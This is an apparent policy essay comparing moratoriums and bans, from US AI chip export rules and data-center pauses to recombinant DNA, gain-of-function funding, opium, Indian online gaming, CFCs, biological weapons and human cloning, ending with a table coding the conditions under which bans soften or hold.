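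Factory capacity may limit Huawei now, and customer demand may limit it later, once it has built more factories. In that case the United States would be accepting stronger Chinese AI today in return for a weaker Chinese chip industry some years from now. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much AI matters in the next few years and on whether Beijing lets in enough American chips to affect Huawei.

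The 25 percent duty makes more sense as a way to present the exception to American voters as a good deal than as a way to achieve either side's aim. It makes the H200 more expensive, which works against taking customers from Huawei. The cap limits China's computing power more directly, and customers willing to pay triple the old price would not be deterred by the duty.

### New restrictions in November

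While Nvidia was winding down its licensed sales, the government was tightening the ban elsewhere. Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them by renting time on computers in other countries. On November 15, BIS (2026) announced a rule to restrict this. It said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is odd because BIS normally writes export rules.

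The rule took effect on November 19. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that a supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

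The rule also requires licenses for sending the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that middlemen there will pass them on. American companies operating in those countries are exempt. The rule repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the department had already stopped enforcing. Morrison Foerster's summary of the main changes does not mention the January policy on the H200, so Nvidia can apparently still apply to sell it.

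Political opinion has turned against such sales. Huang, whom Nvidia's board reinstated on November 23, acknowledged to congressional investigators that some of the company's chips had ended up in China (Gioino (2026), *Troubling and potentially telling*). At a Senate hearing on December 3, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut." Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of risking national security for profit and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

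*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that Nvidia has promised tighter checks on who uses its chips and says it would support limits set by Congress. The AI Overwatch Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would require the Commerce Department to give Congress 30 days' notice before licensing an advanced chip for China. Mast compared this to the oversight Congress already has over missile sales. The executive branch created the H200 exception without a vote in Congress and could withdraw it the same way.

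## Pauses written to end in rules: recombinant DNA and risky virus research

The H200 exception had no stated end. Whoever imposes a moratorium states or at least implies what will end it, so from the start their job includes writing the rules that will replace it.

Since the 1970s, biologists have worked under pauses with an expiry date and pauses that last until a condition is met. A pause with an expiry date ends unless somebody votes to extend it, while one with only a condition continues until somebody declares the condition met, and that person may be slow or may prefer the ban. The choice between a date and a condition also matters for the bills in Congress to pause advanced AI development and new data centers.

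### Scientists stop their own experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or put DNA from animal viruses into them. The pause was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or had found ways to contain them. The committee also called for an international conference and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines.

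Nobody could enforce the letter's request. But it covered only a small part of the field, and the people making it were pausing their own experiments and wanted to resume them. The conference met at Asilomar, California, on February 24–27, 1975, according to the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. Participants agreed almost unanimously that each experiment needed containment to match its risk. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets, or biological, meaning bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Participants advised against a few experiments, including copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. Most other work could resume, seven months after the letter.

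The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the techniques had no practical application yet. The government was losing no tax revenue, and industry was losing no sales. The pressure to end the pause came from the researchers, who also had the expertise to write the rules that would replace it.

NIH issued its guidelines on June 23, 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory that follows good laboratory practice, to P4, with airlocks and sealed cabinets like those used for the deadliest viruses. They still banned six kinds of experiment. The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, so private companies did not have to follow them.

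### Cambridge holds a second pause

On the day NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work. Two weeks later it voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also appointed a board of residents to study the question and later extended the moratorium by three months.

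According to Cambridge Day, the board had seven members, including a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. None had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months, heard both sides as a jury would, and in December unanimously recommended allowing the research under conditions. In February 1977 the council wrote their proposals into law. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, also voted for the ordinance.

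The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* required laboratories to train their staff and submit a safety manual to a new city committee. It went beyond the NIH guidelines, according to its catalog entry. The current version, the *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), requires an annual permit, and the health commissioner may charge a fee for it.

The Cambridge moratorium had an expiry date, and only a narrow majority of the council supported it. If the council had done nothing, the moratorium would have expired and Harvard could have started work under the NIH guidelines. Opponents of the research therefore had good reason to accept local rules while they could still get them.

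In 1981 the Cambridge city council debated whether to keep its rules on recombinant DNA, and one councilor, Sandra Graham, asked why the city should pay for the profits of private industry (The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*). The council kept the rules. Biogen opened in Cambridge shortly afterward, and the city became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology, so the permits evidently did not keep companies away.

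### What justified looser rules

NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and several times after that, and several findings supported these changes. By the early 1980s, most experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest level of containment.

Most researchers used K-12, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that laboratories had grown for decades. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease reviewed studies in which volunteers had swallowed the strain and it had not settled in their guts. The specialists concluded that adding foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic. That year, other researchers found that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so raw animal DNA seldom produces a working protein in bacteria.

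NIH also tested the danger directly. Its scientists put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12, then fed the bacteria to mice and injected mice with them. The bacteria almost never gave the mice polyoma, although tiny amounts of the virus itself did. This is the best evidence because the test came close to the accident people had feared in 1974 and could have confirmed the danger. It is a good reason to relax the rules for K-12, but a weaker one for other bacteria, because it covered only one virus in one weakened host.

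The lack of known accidents also reassured people, but nobody was looking for infections systematically. Many of the experts who judged the evidence wanted to do the research themselves. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have extended the rules to private laboratories, but passed none.

In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards, including unmodified germs, and cut paperwork for low-risk work (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)). The agency was still considering the draft in late November.

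### The funding pause on risky viruses

In 2012 two teams published experiments that altered a deadly bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. Researchers call work that gives a microbe new or stronger abilities "gain of function". In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought they had killed, and the Food and Drug Administration found old vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room. That October the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread. The National Institutes of Health identified 21 affected projects or awards, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the federal audit office, GAO.

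The pause on funding for risky virus research had no expiry date and was to last until the government had weighed the risks and adopted a policy. The officials who had to finish that policy had no experiments of their own on hold. A federal advisory board made its recommendations in 2016, and NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had a review process ready (The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017)). The pause lasted 38 months, more than five times as long as the wait for Asilomar.

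Under the new process, a funding agency such as NIH decided whether a proposal was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use a pathogen enhanced in ways that could cause a pandemic. If so, it sent the proposal to an HHS group, which gave non-binding advice.

That group reviewed four projects in about seven years, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, the department's own record. Two were bird-flu projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted. The group approved them with changes, and their funding became available again in 2019. It found the risky parts of the other two, referred in 2019 and 2024, unacceptable as proposed. According to GAO, however, the group found the project referred in 2019 acceptable with extra safeguards, and NIH funded it after the researchers switched to other methods. In both accounts, the government did not pay for the risky part.

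There may have been only four reviews because such experiments are rare, because scientists avoided proposing them, or because NIH failed to refer them. GAO could not rule out the last explanation, because HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against such research, reports in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* that the government's advisory board thought NIH referred too few projects. The process did not cover privately funded work. By December 2025 HHS had still not adopted GAO's 2023 recommendations for clearer terms and more openness, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

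### A second pause, from 2025

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced rules that would send more experiments to special review starting in May 2025. That month, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told the White House science office to replace the rules within 120 days. The replacement came on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

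The 2025 suspension stopped more than the experiments that had alarmed people. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, reports that NIH suspended 40 projects and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 suspended awards for work on the disease. The American Society for Microbiology said that some of the halted experiments had been standard practice for more than 40 years. The scientists who chose what to stop in 1974 knew the field in detail, whereas NIH staff in 2025 were applying a definition broad enough to include much ordinary research on how germs cause disease.

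*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that is likely to have any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, helping it evade vaccines, and recreating an extinct germ. A new independent body reviews projects that only might have such an outcome. The new review differs from the 2017 one in what reviewers can allow.

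| | 2017 review | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Germs covered | Those likely to spread widely and kill or sicken many people | Any that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment |
| Who first identifies a risky project | The funding agency | The researcher, in writing, with the institution |
| Reviewers | A group within HHS | One independent body for the whole government |
| Can a dangerous experiment go ahead? | Yes, if the benefits justify the risks and no safer method would work | No, only work that the reviewers place outside the banned category |

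The last distinction is less firm than it looks, because a footnote tells researchers to weigh possible medical benefits when judging whether an experiment could seriously harm society. The definition itself now involves balancing risks and benefits. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy's implementation could range from "too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The ban still does not cover private research, and extending it would require new legislation.

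The 2025 suspension ends when agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. The policy gave them 90 days to set up the body and 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance, though another passage allows 180 days. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of federal rule changes, still described the flagged projects as paused. HHS had said only that a federally funded research center would run the review body and that details would follow.

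An end condition like this one is precise but weak, because nothing happens to an agency that misses the deadline. The delay hurts laboratories whose grants run out and whose staff have to find other jobs. When the suspension ends, some projects will move to a review and others to a permanent funding ban.

### Local pauses on data centers

Many American cities and counties have recently paused approval of new data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. Residents complain about noise, water use and electricity bills. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year pause in August 2025 after a company proposed a data center near the city's drinking-water wells. DeKalb County, outside Atlanta, began a 100-day pause in July 2025 and by December had extended it to June 2026. The usual aim is a zoning ordinance that requires each project to get a special permit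 and meet limits on noise and distance from homes.

Property law makes it credible that these pauses will end. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, but it suggested that judges be especially skeptical of moratoriums longer than a year. A county that keeps extending its pause without writing rules therefore risks a lawsuit.

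The clearest case of a pause ending in a charge involves AEP Ohio, a power company that stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023 because its transmission lines were nearly full. In July 2025 the state's utility regulator approved special terms for data centers, and the company lifted its pause. A large new data center now has to pay for at least 85 percent of the power it reserves, for up to 12 years, even if it uses less. One that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 pays for 85. Requests for power then fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000, which suggests that many had been speculative. AEP Ohio makes money by delivering electricity, so it had a strong reason to end the pause, and it had proposed the new terms itself.

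Ireland's grid operator stopped offering new connections around Dublin in the early 2020s. In December 2025 the country's energy regulator replaced that informal ban with conditions. New data centers must provide generation or storage that can match their demand, and most of their electricity must eventually come from new Irish renewable sources.

In February 2022, the Dutch government stopped approving the largest data centers, initially for nine months, while it wrote a national rule. The pause ended when the government said it would, but the new rule permanently barred these centers everywhere except two areas in the north, where some already stood.

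## Bans that held, and licensed trades that were banned

Other policies besides the Dutch rule on data centers have become stricter. Governments have banned trades that had paid them taxes for years. They have also kept some bans for decades without replacing them with licenses, so bans do not always soften.

### Opium in colonial Southeast Asia

In the late nineteenth century, the British and French colonies in Southeast Asia made money from opium. At first they mostly auctioned sales rights to private merchants, and later they ran government monopolies. In the Straits Settlements, the British colony that included Singapore, opium supplied around half of public revenue in the early 1900s, a larger share than liquor taxes ever supplied in the United States. Yet between the 1890s and the 1940s these governments restricted the trade and finally banned it.

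Berridge (2021), in a review of *Empires of Vice* by the political scientist Diana Kim, mentions three causes of the colonial opium bans: growing medical concern about the drug, moral campaigns against the trade between India and China, and the system of international control that developed under the League of Nations. Kim gives more weight to minor officials in the colonies, who kept the accounts, inspected the shops and wrote the reports. Over the years they described opium as a cause of crime, ruin and unstable budgets, and their superiors came to treat these descriptions as established fact. By the time reformers in Europe demanded a ban, the colonial governments' own files were full of arguments against the trade.

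Officials described different problems in different colonies. In Burma they wrote that opium was morally wrecking the Burmese, and in 1894 the government barred most Burmese from using it, though Chinese and Indian residents could still buy it. In Malaya they worried about depending on a single source of income. The Straits Settlements set up a reserve fund in 1925 to replace opium revenue, starting it with 30 million Straits dollars and adding a tenth of each year's revenue. By the 1930s, the monopoly in French Indochina had far more opium than it could sell.

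Kim's account explains well why officials stopped defending the revenue, but it is less useful for explaining when the final bans came. Britain announced in November 1943 that it would prohibit opium smoking in the territories it recovered from Japan. Japan still held them, so Britain was collecting no opium revenue there and the decision cost the treasury nothing that year. The French ended their monopoly after the war, but French military intelligence then secretly traded opium from the highlands to pay for operations against the Vietnamese communists. Siam, which no European power colonized, kept its own opium monopoly until 1959.

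The reserve fund in the Straits Settlements, like the American income tax before Prohibition, gave officials another source of money before they had to give up the old one.

### India taxes online money games, then bans them

India went from a heavy tax to a ban in less than two years. From October 1, 2023, it charged a 28 percent goods and services tax (GST) on online games played for money, such as rummy, poker and fantasy cricket. The companies wanted to pay tax only on their fees, but the government taxed everything that players put in. If a player staked 100 rupees and the platform kept 10, the tax came to 28 rupees, nearly three times the platform's fee.

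Rediff's *Online Gaming GST* reports the finance minister's announcement that receipts from online gaming rose from 13.5 billion rupees to 69.1 billion (about $830 million) in the first six months of the tax. This was still less than 1 percent of all the GST India collects.

On August 20, 2025, India's government introduced a bill to ban online games played for money. Parliament passed it the next day, and the president signed it on August 22. The ban covers any online game in which a user pays money or other stakes hoping to win money, whether the game depends on skill, chance or both, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Bill Summary Online Gaming Bill 2025* (2025). Anyone who offers such a game can face three years in prison and a fine of 10 million rupees, about $115,000. Banks may not process the payments, and nobody may advertise the games. Players face no penalty. E-sports and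 games without stakes remain lawful, and a new authority will register them.

In the Press Information Bureau's *Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Bill, 2025* (2025), the government blamed the games for addiction, lost savings, suicides, money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The minister responsible cited an estimate that the games had harmed 450 million people, who lost more than 200 billion rupees. That averages about 444 rupees ($5) each, so most of these people can't have lost much, though the average doesn't show how much the heaviest players lost. The total is more believable, because the industry put its annual revenue at more than 310 billion rupees, and platforms earn their revenue from what players lose.

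An unnamed government source, quoted in Rediff's *Online Money Gaming* (2025), said that the government had chosen welfare over revenue and that milder measures had failed. The government "tried to check it through GST, but it was being bypassed", and a plan for a regulatory body had run into a conflict of interest. Rules from April 2023 would have let self-regulatory bodies decide which money games were permissible.

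The industry said it paid more than 200 billion rupees a year in direct and indirect taxes and warned that a ban would destroy jobs, but it was banned anyway. Part of the reason may be that the companies paid tax but never had a secure license. Their right to operate depended on court rulings that games of skill were not gambling, which several states disputed. American sportsbooks hold state licenses and have so far faced higher taxes instead of a ban.

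Tamil Nadu and Karnataka had passed their own bans on online gaming in 2021, and their high courts struck them down. On May 27, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed those rulings. It held that staking money on a game makes it gambling, however much skill is involved, and that nobody has a fundamental right to trade in gambling (*India Supreme Court Rejects Junglee Review Pleas On Gaming Bans*, 2026). States may regulate to protect "public order", which the judges read to include social and economic disturbances as well as riots (Shrivastava, *Why Supreme Court Held State Laws Banning Online Gaming Are Traceable To "Public Order"*, 2026). In October the court refused to reconsider its decision.

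On the same day in May, the court upheld the 28 percent tax, even for years before the 2023 change in the law. webindia123's *Online gaming firms move Supreme Court seeking review of verdict* (2026) puts the back taxes at about 1.5 trillion rupees, or more than $15 billion. A lawyer for several of the companies told Business Today (2026) that the demands were several times more than the companies had ever earned, and that most had closed or changed their business. Tupikova's *India Cuts GST Demands on Dream11, Gameskraft and Games24x7 by 75%* (2026) reports that in October tax officers cut three of the largest demands by 75 percent after recalculating them from players' deposits. Taxing deposits instead of bets greatly reduces the demands because players bet their winnings again. Someone who deposits 100 rupees and stakes the money four times has bet 400 rupees.

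India raised the GST rate on online gaming to 40 percent in September 2025, a month after Parliament passed the ban (Asher, 2026, in *Supreme Court Upholds Retrospective GST on Online Gaming and Gambling*). India therefore taxes an activity it prohibits, as the United States did with cannabis after 1937.

The challenge to the national ban is still open. The Supreme Court agreed in August 2026 to hold a final hearing, according to SahilOnline's *SC to hear pleas challenging new online gaming law* (2026). Some petitioners argue that a complete ban violates the right to carry on a trade, but that argument looks hard to win after the May ruling. The ruling might help them argue that Parliament had no power to impose the ban, because the Indian constitution gives the states power over betting and gambling, and that would cover every money game if all of them are gambling.

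The ban closed the domestic industry almost at once, although the act did not come into force until May 1, 2026. Flutter, which owns FanDuel, stopped Junglee's money games in India on the day the president signed the act. It had expected about $200 million in revenue from India that year.

It is much less clear whether people stopped gambling. Banerjee and Banerjee (2026), in *Behavioural Reallocation after the Online Gaming Ban*, surveyed 3,000 people in and around Delhi, in Tamil Nadu and in Maharashtra who had played for money before the ban. The share using foreign platforms rose from 67.6 percent to 85.6 percent. Outlook Business (2026), in *India's Real-Money Gaming Ban Drives Users to Unregulated Offshore Platforms, Says Report*, reports that the share playing on foreign sites every day rose from 2 or 3 percent to more than 40 percent.

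These figures are weaker evidence against the ban than they seem. About two-thirds of the respondents already used foreign sites, so the ban could only push the other 970 or so toward them. A little more than half of them started, and more than 400 people reported no foreign play at all. CUTS International's *Offshore Betting Platform Usage Increased Nearly 14% After Online Gambling Ban* describes a non-random sample, built partly by participants recruiting people they knew. Friends of a person who gambles on foreign sites are more likely than average to do the same. A communications consultancy also supported the project. Another estimate, based on phone-usage data published by the games investor Lumikai, is that roughly one in three players may have moved to foreign sites (Business Today's *Real-money gaming ban backfires* (2026)).

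Neither source includes people who would have started playing without the ban. There could be many of them, because some companies allegedly spent up to 70 percent of their revenue on promotion, according to the University of Exeter's summary of an analysis that defends the ban. Without those advertisements, fewer people will take up the games. But the remaining players have moved to sites that Indian authorities can block but not inspect. The government had blocked more than 7,800 links by early 2026, and operators can quickly replace a blocked address with a new one.

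### Thailand closes an open market

Thailand took cannabis off its list of narcotics in June 2022. Anutin Charnvirakul, then the health minister, had campaigned on the change, and his party expected a law regulating the trade to follow, but parliament never passed one. About 18,000 shops eventually opened under a few ministry rules, such as a ban on sales to people under 20. Complaints grew about teenage use and about smell and smoke in tourist areas, and British customs officers kept finding Thai cannabis in airline passengers' suitcases.

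In June 2025 Anutin's party left the governing coalition. Within days a health minister from another party signed an order that allowed shops to sell cannabis flower only to people with a prescription. Anutin became prime minister that September but did not bring back open sale in his first months.

Thailand's cannabis market had many sellers but no statute governing it. One minister had opened it by removing cannabis from the list of narcotics, and another could close it by order. That order did not fully restore the old ban, since growing and selling cannabis for medical use stayed legal. Thailand has therefore moved from prohibition to an open market and then to something like the American medical exemption, which in many states led back to sales to all adults.

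Caulkins gives other examples of rules becoming stricter. Several American states have banned kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects, or are considering a ban. A few years after Oregon voters removed criminal penalties for drug possession, the state restored them. Overdose deaths had risen after the vote, but he thinks the likelier cause was fentanyl, which reached the state at about the same time. Legislators may therefore have reversed the policy because of harm it did not cause.

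### The Montreal Protocol and the CFC tax

A government can also use permits and taxes to bring in a ban. The best example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays, foam and the cleaning of circuit boards. In the mid-1980s the world made about a million tonnes of them a year. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning badly every spring.

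In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by about the end of the century. They tightened it in 1990 and 1992, requiring those countries to stop production by the start of 1996, apart from a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had until 2010, and richer countries paid into a fund to help them. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty.

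The United States met its limits with tradable allowances. The Environmental Protection Agency gave each producer and importer a quantity based on its business in 1986, then reduced the total year by year. A company that could cut back cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that could not. The limit made CFCs scarce, which would have raised their price and given the producers a windfall, so Congress took some of that money with a tax. From January 1990 the rate was $1.37 a pound, multiplied by how much ozone each chemical destroyed compared with a standard CFC. The tax on CFC-113, a solvent with a rating of 0.8, was therefore about $1.10 a pound. The basic rate rose to $3.35 in 1993 and $5.35 in 1995, for chemicals that had cost less than a dollar a pound.

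To see how the tax and the cap interact, suppose a pound of CFC costs $0.80 to make and buyers would pay $2.50 a pound for the quantity the cap allows.

| Tax per pound | Price to buyers | Quantity sold | Producer's gain per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.50 | At the cap | $1.70 |
| $1.37 | $2.50 | At the cap | $0.33 |
| $3.35 | $4.15 | Below the cap | None |

The lower tax changes nothing for buyers and moves most of the windfall to the treasury. The higher tax exceeds the whole windfall, so the price rises and sales drop below the legal limit. In the early 1990s American companies used fewer CFCs than their allowances permitted, which suggests that by then the tax and cheaper alternatives were cutting use more than the cap was.

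The CFC phase-out was bearable mainly because there were alternatives. DuPont, the largest producer, had looked for replacements in the 1970s but put the work aside because they would cost several times as much. It resumed the research in 1986, and in March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Carmakers switched their air conditioners to a new refrigerant, HFC-134a. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water, or to make boards that didn't need cleaning. Most of the replacements were not yet on sale when governments signed the treaty, and the limits helped create them by making them worth selling. But the limits could do this only because substitutes were chemically possible, and chemists already had good reason to think they would work.

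CFC producers could also make the replacements and sell them for more, which helped the ban hold. Brewers in 1920 had no comparable replacement, since near-beer was a poor substitute and sold for less.

People did break the ban. In the mid-1990s, millions of American cars still had air conditioners that needed CFC-12, and the rising tax made smuggling it very profitable. Smugglers brought large amounts through Miami, sometimes labeled as recycled gas, which was still legal. The trade faded as the old cars wore out. In a worse case, scientists reported in 2018 that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where some foam makers had gone back to the banned chemical because it was cheaper. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities cracked down.

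Scientists could detect the new CFC emissions without inspecting factories. CFCs have no natural source and stay in the air for decades, so a few monitoring stations can estimate global emissions, and wind patterns show roughly where they came from. Even so, scientists took about six years to notice the new emissions and publish their findings.

### Biological weapons

A ban may last because it stops people, or because few people wanted to do the forbidden thing. One way to tell is to look at what people did before the ban, or in places that never adopted one. The CFC ban clearly stopped something industry wanted to do, since industry had been using a million tonnes a year.

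Germ weapons pass this test less clearly. Several governments, including those of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, developed them in the twentieth century, and Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War. President Nixon ended the American program in 1969. Advisers had told him that the weapons were slow and hard to control, that nuclear weapons already deterred attack, and that American research might show poorer countries how to get a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States had nuclear weapons as a substitute and had lost much of its interest in germ weapons before any treaty required it to stop.

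The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Nearly every country has joined. The convention has no inspectors, and talks on adding them collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

Violations are hard to detect because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, and a small building can hold a dangerous program. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, took advantage of this to break the treaty. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organization, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

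In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons program. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, then led a team that mapped where the victims had been on a single day and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

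Iraq, which had signed the Biological Weapons Convention but not yet ratified it, made anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War. Although United Nations inspectors had far wider powers there than the convention gives anyone, Iraq did not admit the full program until 1995, after a senior official defected. The US State Department believes that Russia and North Korea have offensive programs today, though Russia denies having one.

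The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted for half a century partly because violations have been secret. A bootlegger's customers can vote for repeal, and Nvidia can lobby for a license, but a government with a hidden germ program gains nothing by arguing that such weapons should be legal. It would be admitting what it was doing and inviting its rivals to follow. The treaty can therefore survive while a large member violates it. The convention probably did discourage some countries, and no government has openly defended these weapons since. It is impossible to say how many would have built them without it, since most had a stronger army or a nuclear ally to rely on.

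### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Governments quickly moved to ban human cloning. The Council of Europe adopted a treaty against it in 1998. The British government believed that existing law covered it until a judge ruled otherwise in November 2001, and Parliament banned it within three weeks, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. Dozens of other countries also ban it.

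The United States has no federal ban on cloning people. The House of Representatives passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never did, because legislators disagreed about whether to also forbid cloning embryos for research. The same dispute kept the United Nations from writing a binding treaty, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a declaration instead. Most American states have no ban either. The Food and Drug Administration says that anyone wanting to clone a person would need its permission, which it would not currently give. This licensing requirement works as a ban, though nobody has tested it in court.

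Nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious group that believes aliens created humanity, said it had produced one, but it never allowed a DNA test. Such a test would be simple, because a clone has the same nuclear DNA as the person who supplied the cell. Detecting the procedure would be much harder, because a fertility clinic could do it in private.

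The bans on human cloning seem to have held completely, but they had little to prevent. The Scottish team that cloned Dolly the sheep made 277 attempts to get one lamb. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy infants. Trying this with women would cause many miscarriages and probably some badly ill children. People who want a child can also use fertility treatment, donated eggs or sperm, or adoption, and few of them want a genetic copy of somebody. Some demand might appear if cloning became safe, since people already pay about $50,000 to clone a dead dog.

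A related case suggests that people are more likely to break a ban when the technique is easier. Chinese rules had forbidden clinics to implant genetically altered embryos since 2003, but the gene-editing tool CRISPR, first described in 2012, made such alterations cheap and fairly simple. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Most scientists condemned the experiment, partly because doctors already had safe ways to keep the father's infection from reaching the children. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

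## Which conditions separate bans that soften from bans that last

The bans on cloning people and on lawn darts have lasted for decades with little trouble, while Prohibition in the United States lasted less than fourteen years. Almost any single outcome is easy to explain afterwards, so a fairer comparison uses the same questions for every case, worded so that two people with the same facts would usually give the same answers.

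### Ten conditions

Seven conditions might end a ban, and four might preserve it. Strong private demand and little private demand are opposites, so one question covers both, and ten questions cover all eleven conditions.

| Short name | The condition is present if | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Private buyers or users want the thing badly and cut back only a little when its price rises | Ends a ban |
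| Hidden | Officials usually need a search, an informant or a defector to find a violation | Ends a ban |
| Revenue | A tax on the trade would supply at least 1 percent of government receipts, at a time when money is short | Ends a ban |
| Nearby | People can lawfully buy or do the same thing in another state or country | Ends a ban |
| Exempt | Some group may lawfully do the banned thing, or something close to it, and has the means to lobby | Ends a ban |
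| Industry | Organized suppliers offer to work under rules or taxes | Ends a ban |
| Draft | A written system of permits or taxes exists, or already works somewhere | Ends a ban |
| Substitute | A lawful alternative does most of the same job without costing users much more | Preserves a ban |
| Few | About twenty suppliers or fewer account for nearly all of the activity | Preserves a ban |
| Irreversible | One violation could do widespread damage that nobody could undo | Preserves a ban |

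Economists have price elasticities for only a few of these products, so the demand codes are based on how many people wanted each product and how much they spent on it, which is a weaker test than the definition requires.

### Fifteen cases

The codes for bans that eased describe the situation just before the change. A question mark means the evidence is mixed or missing. Local pauses on data centers do not appear, because most are too recent to have an outcome.

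| Case | Outcome | Demand | Hidden | Revenue | Nearby | Exempt | Industry | Draft | Substitute | Few | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, United States | Eased | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| State lotteries | Eased | yes | yes | ? | yes | no | no | yes | ? | no | no |
| Sports betting, United States | Eased | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | ? | no | no |
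| Cannabis, US states | Eased | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Cannabis, Thailand | Eased, then tightened | yes | yes | no | no | ? | ? | no | no | no | no |
| Strong encryption | Eased | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | ? |
| AI chips for China | Partly eased | yes | yes | no | ? | yes | yes | ? | ? | yes | no |
| Recombinant DNA | Eased | ? | ? | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | ? |
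| Risky virus research | Eased, then tightened | no | ? | no | yes | ? | ? | yes | ? | yes | yes |
| CFCs | Held | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Biological weapons | Held | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | ? | yes |
| Human cloning | Held | no | yes | no | ? | yes | no | no | yes | ? | no |
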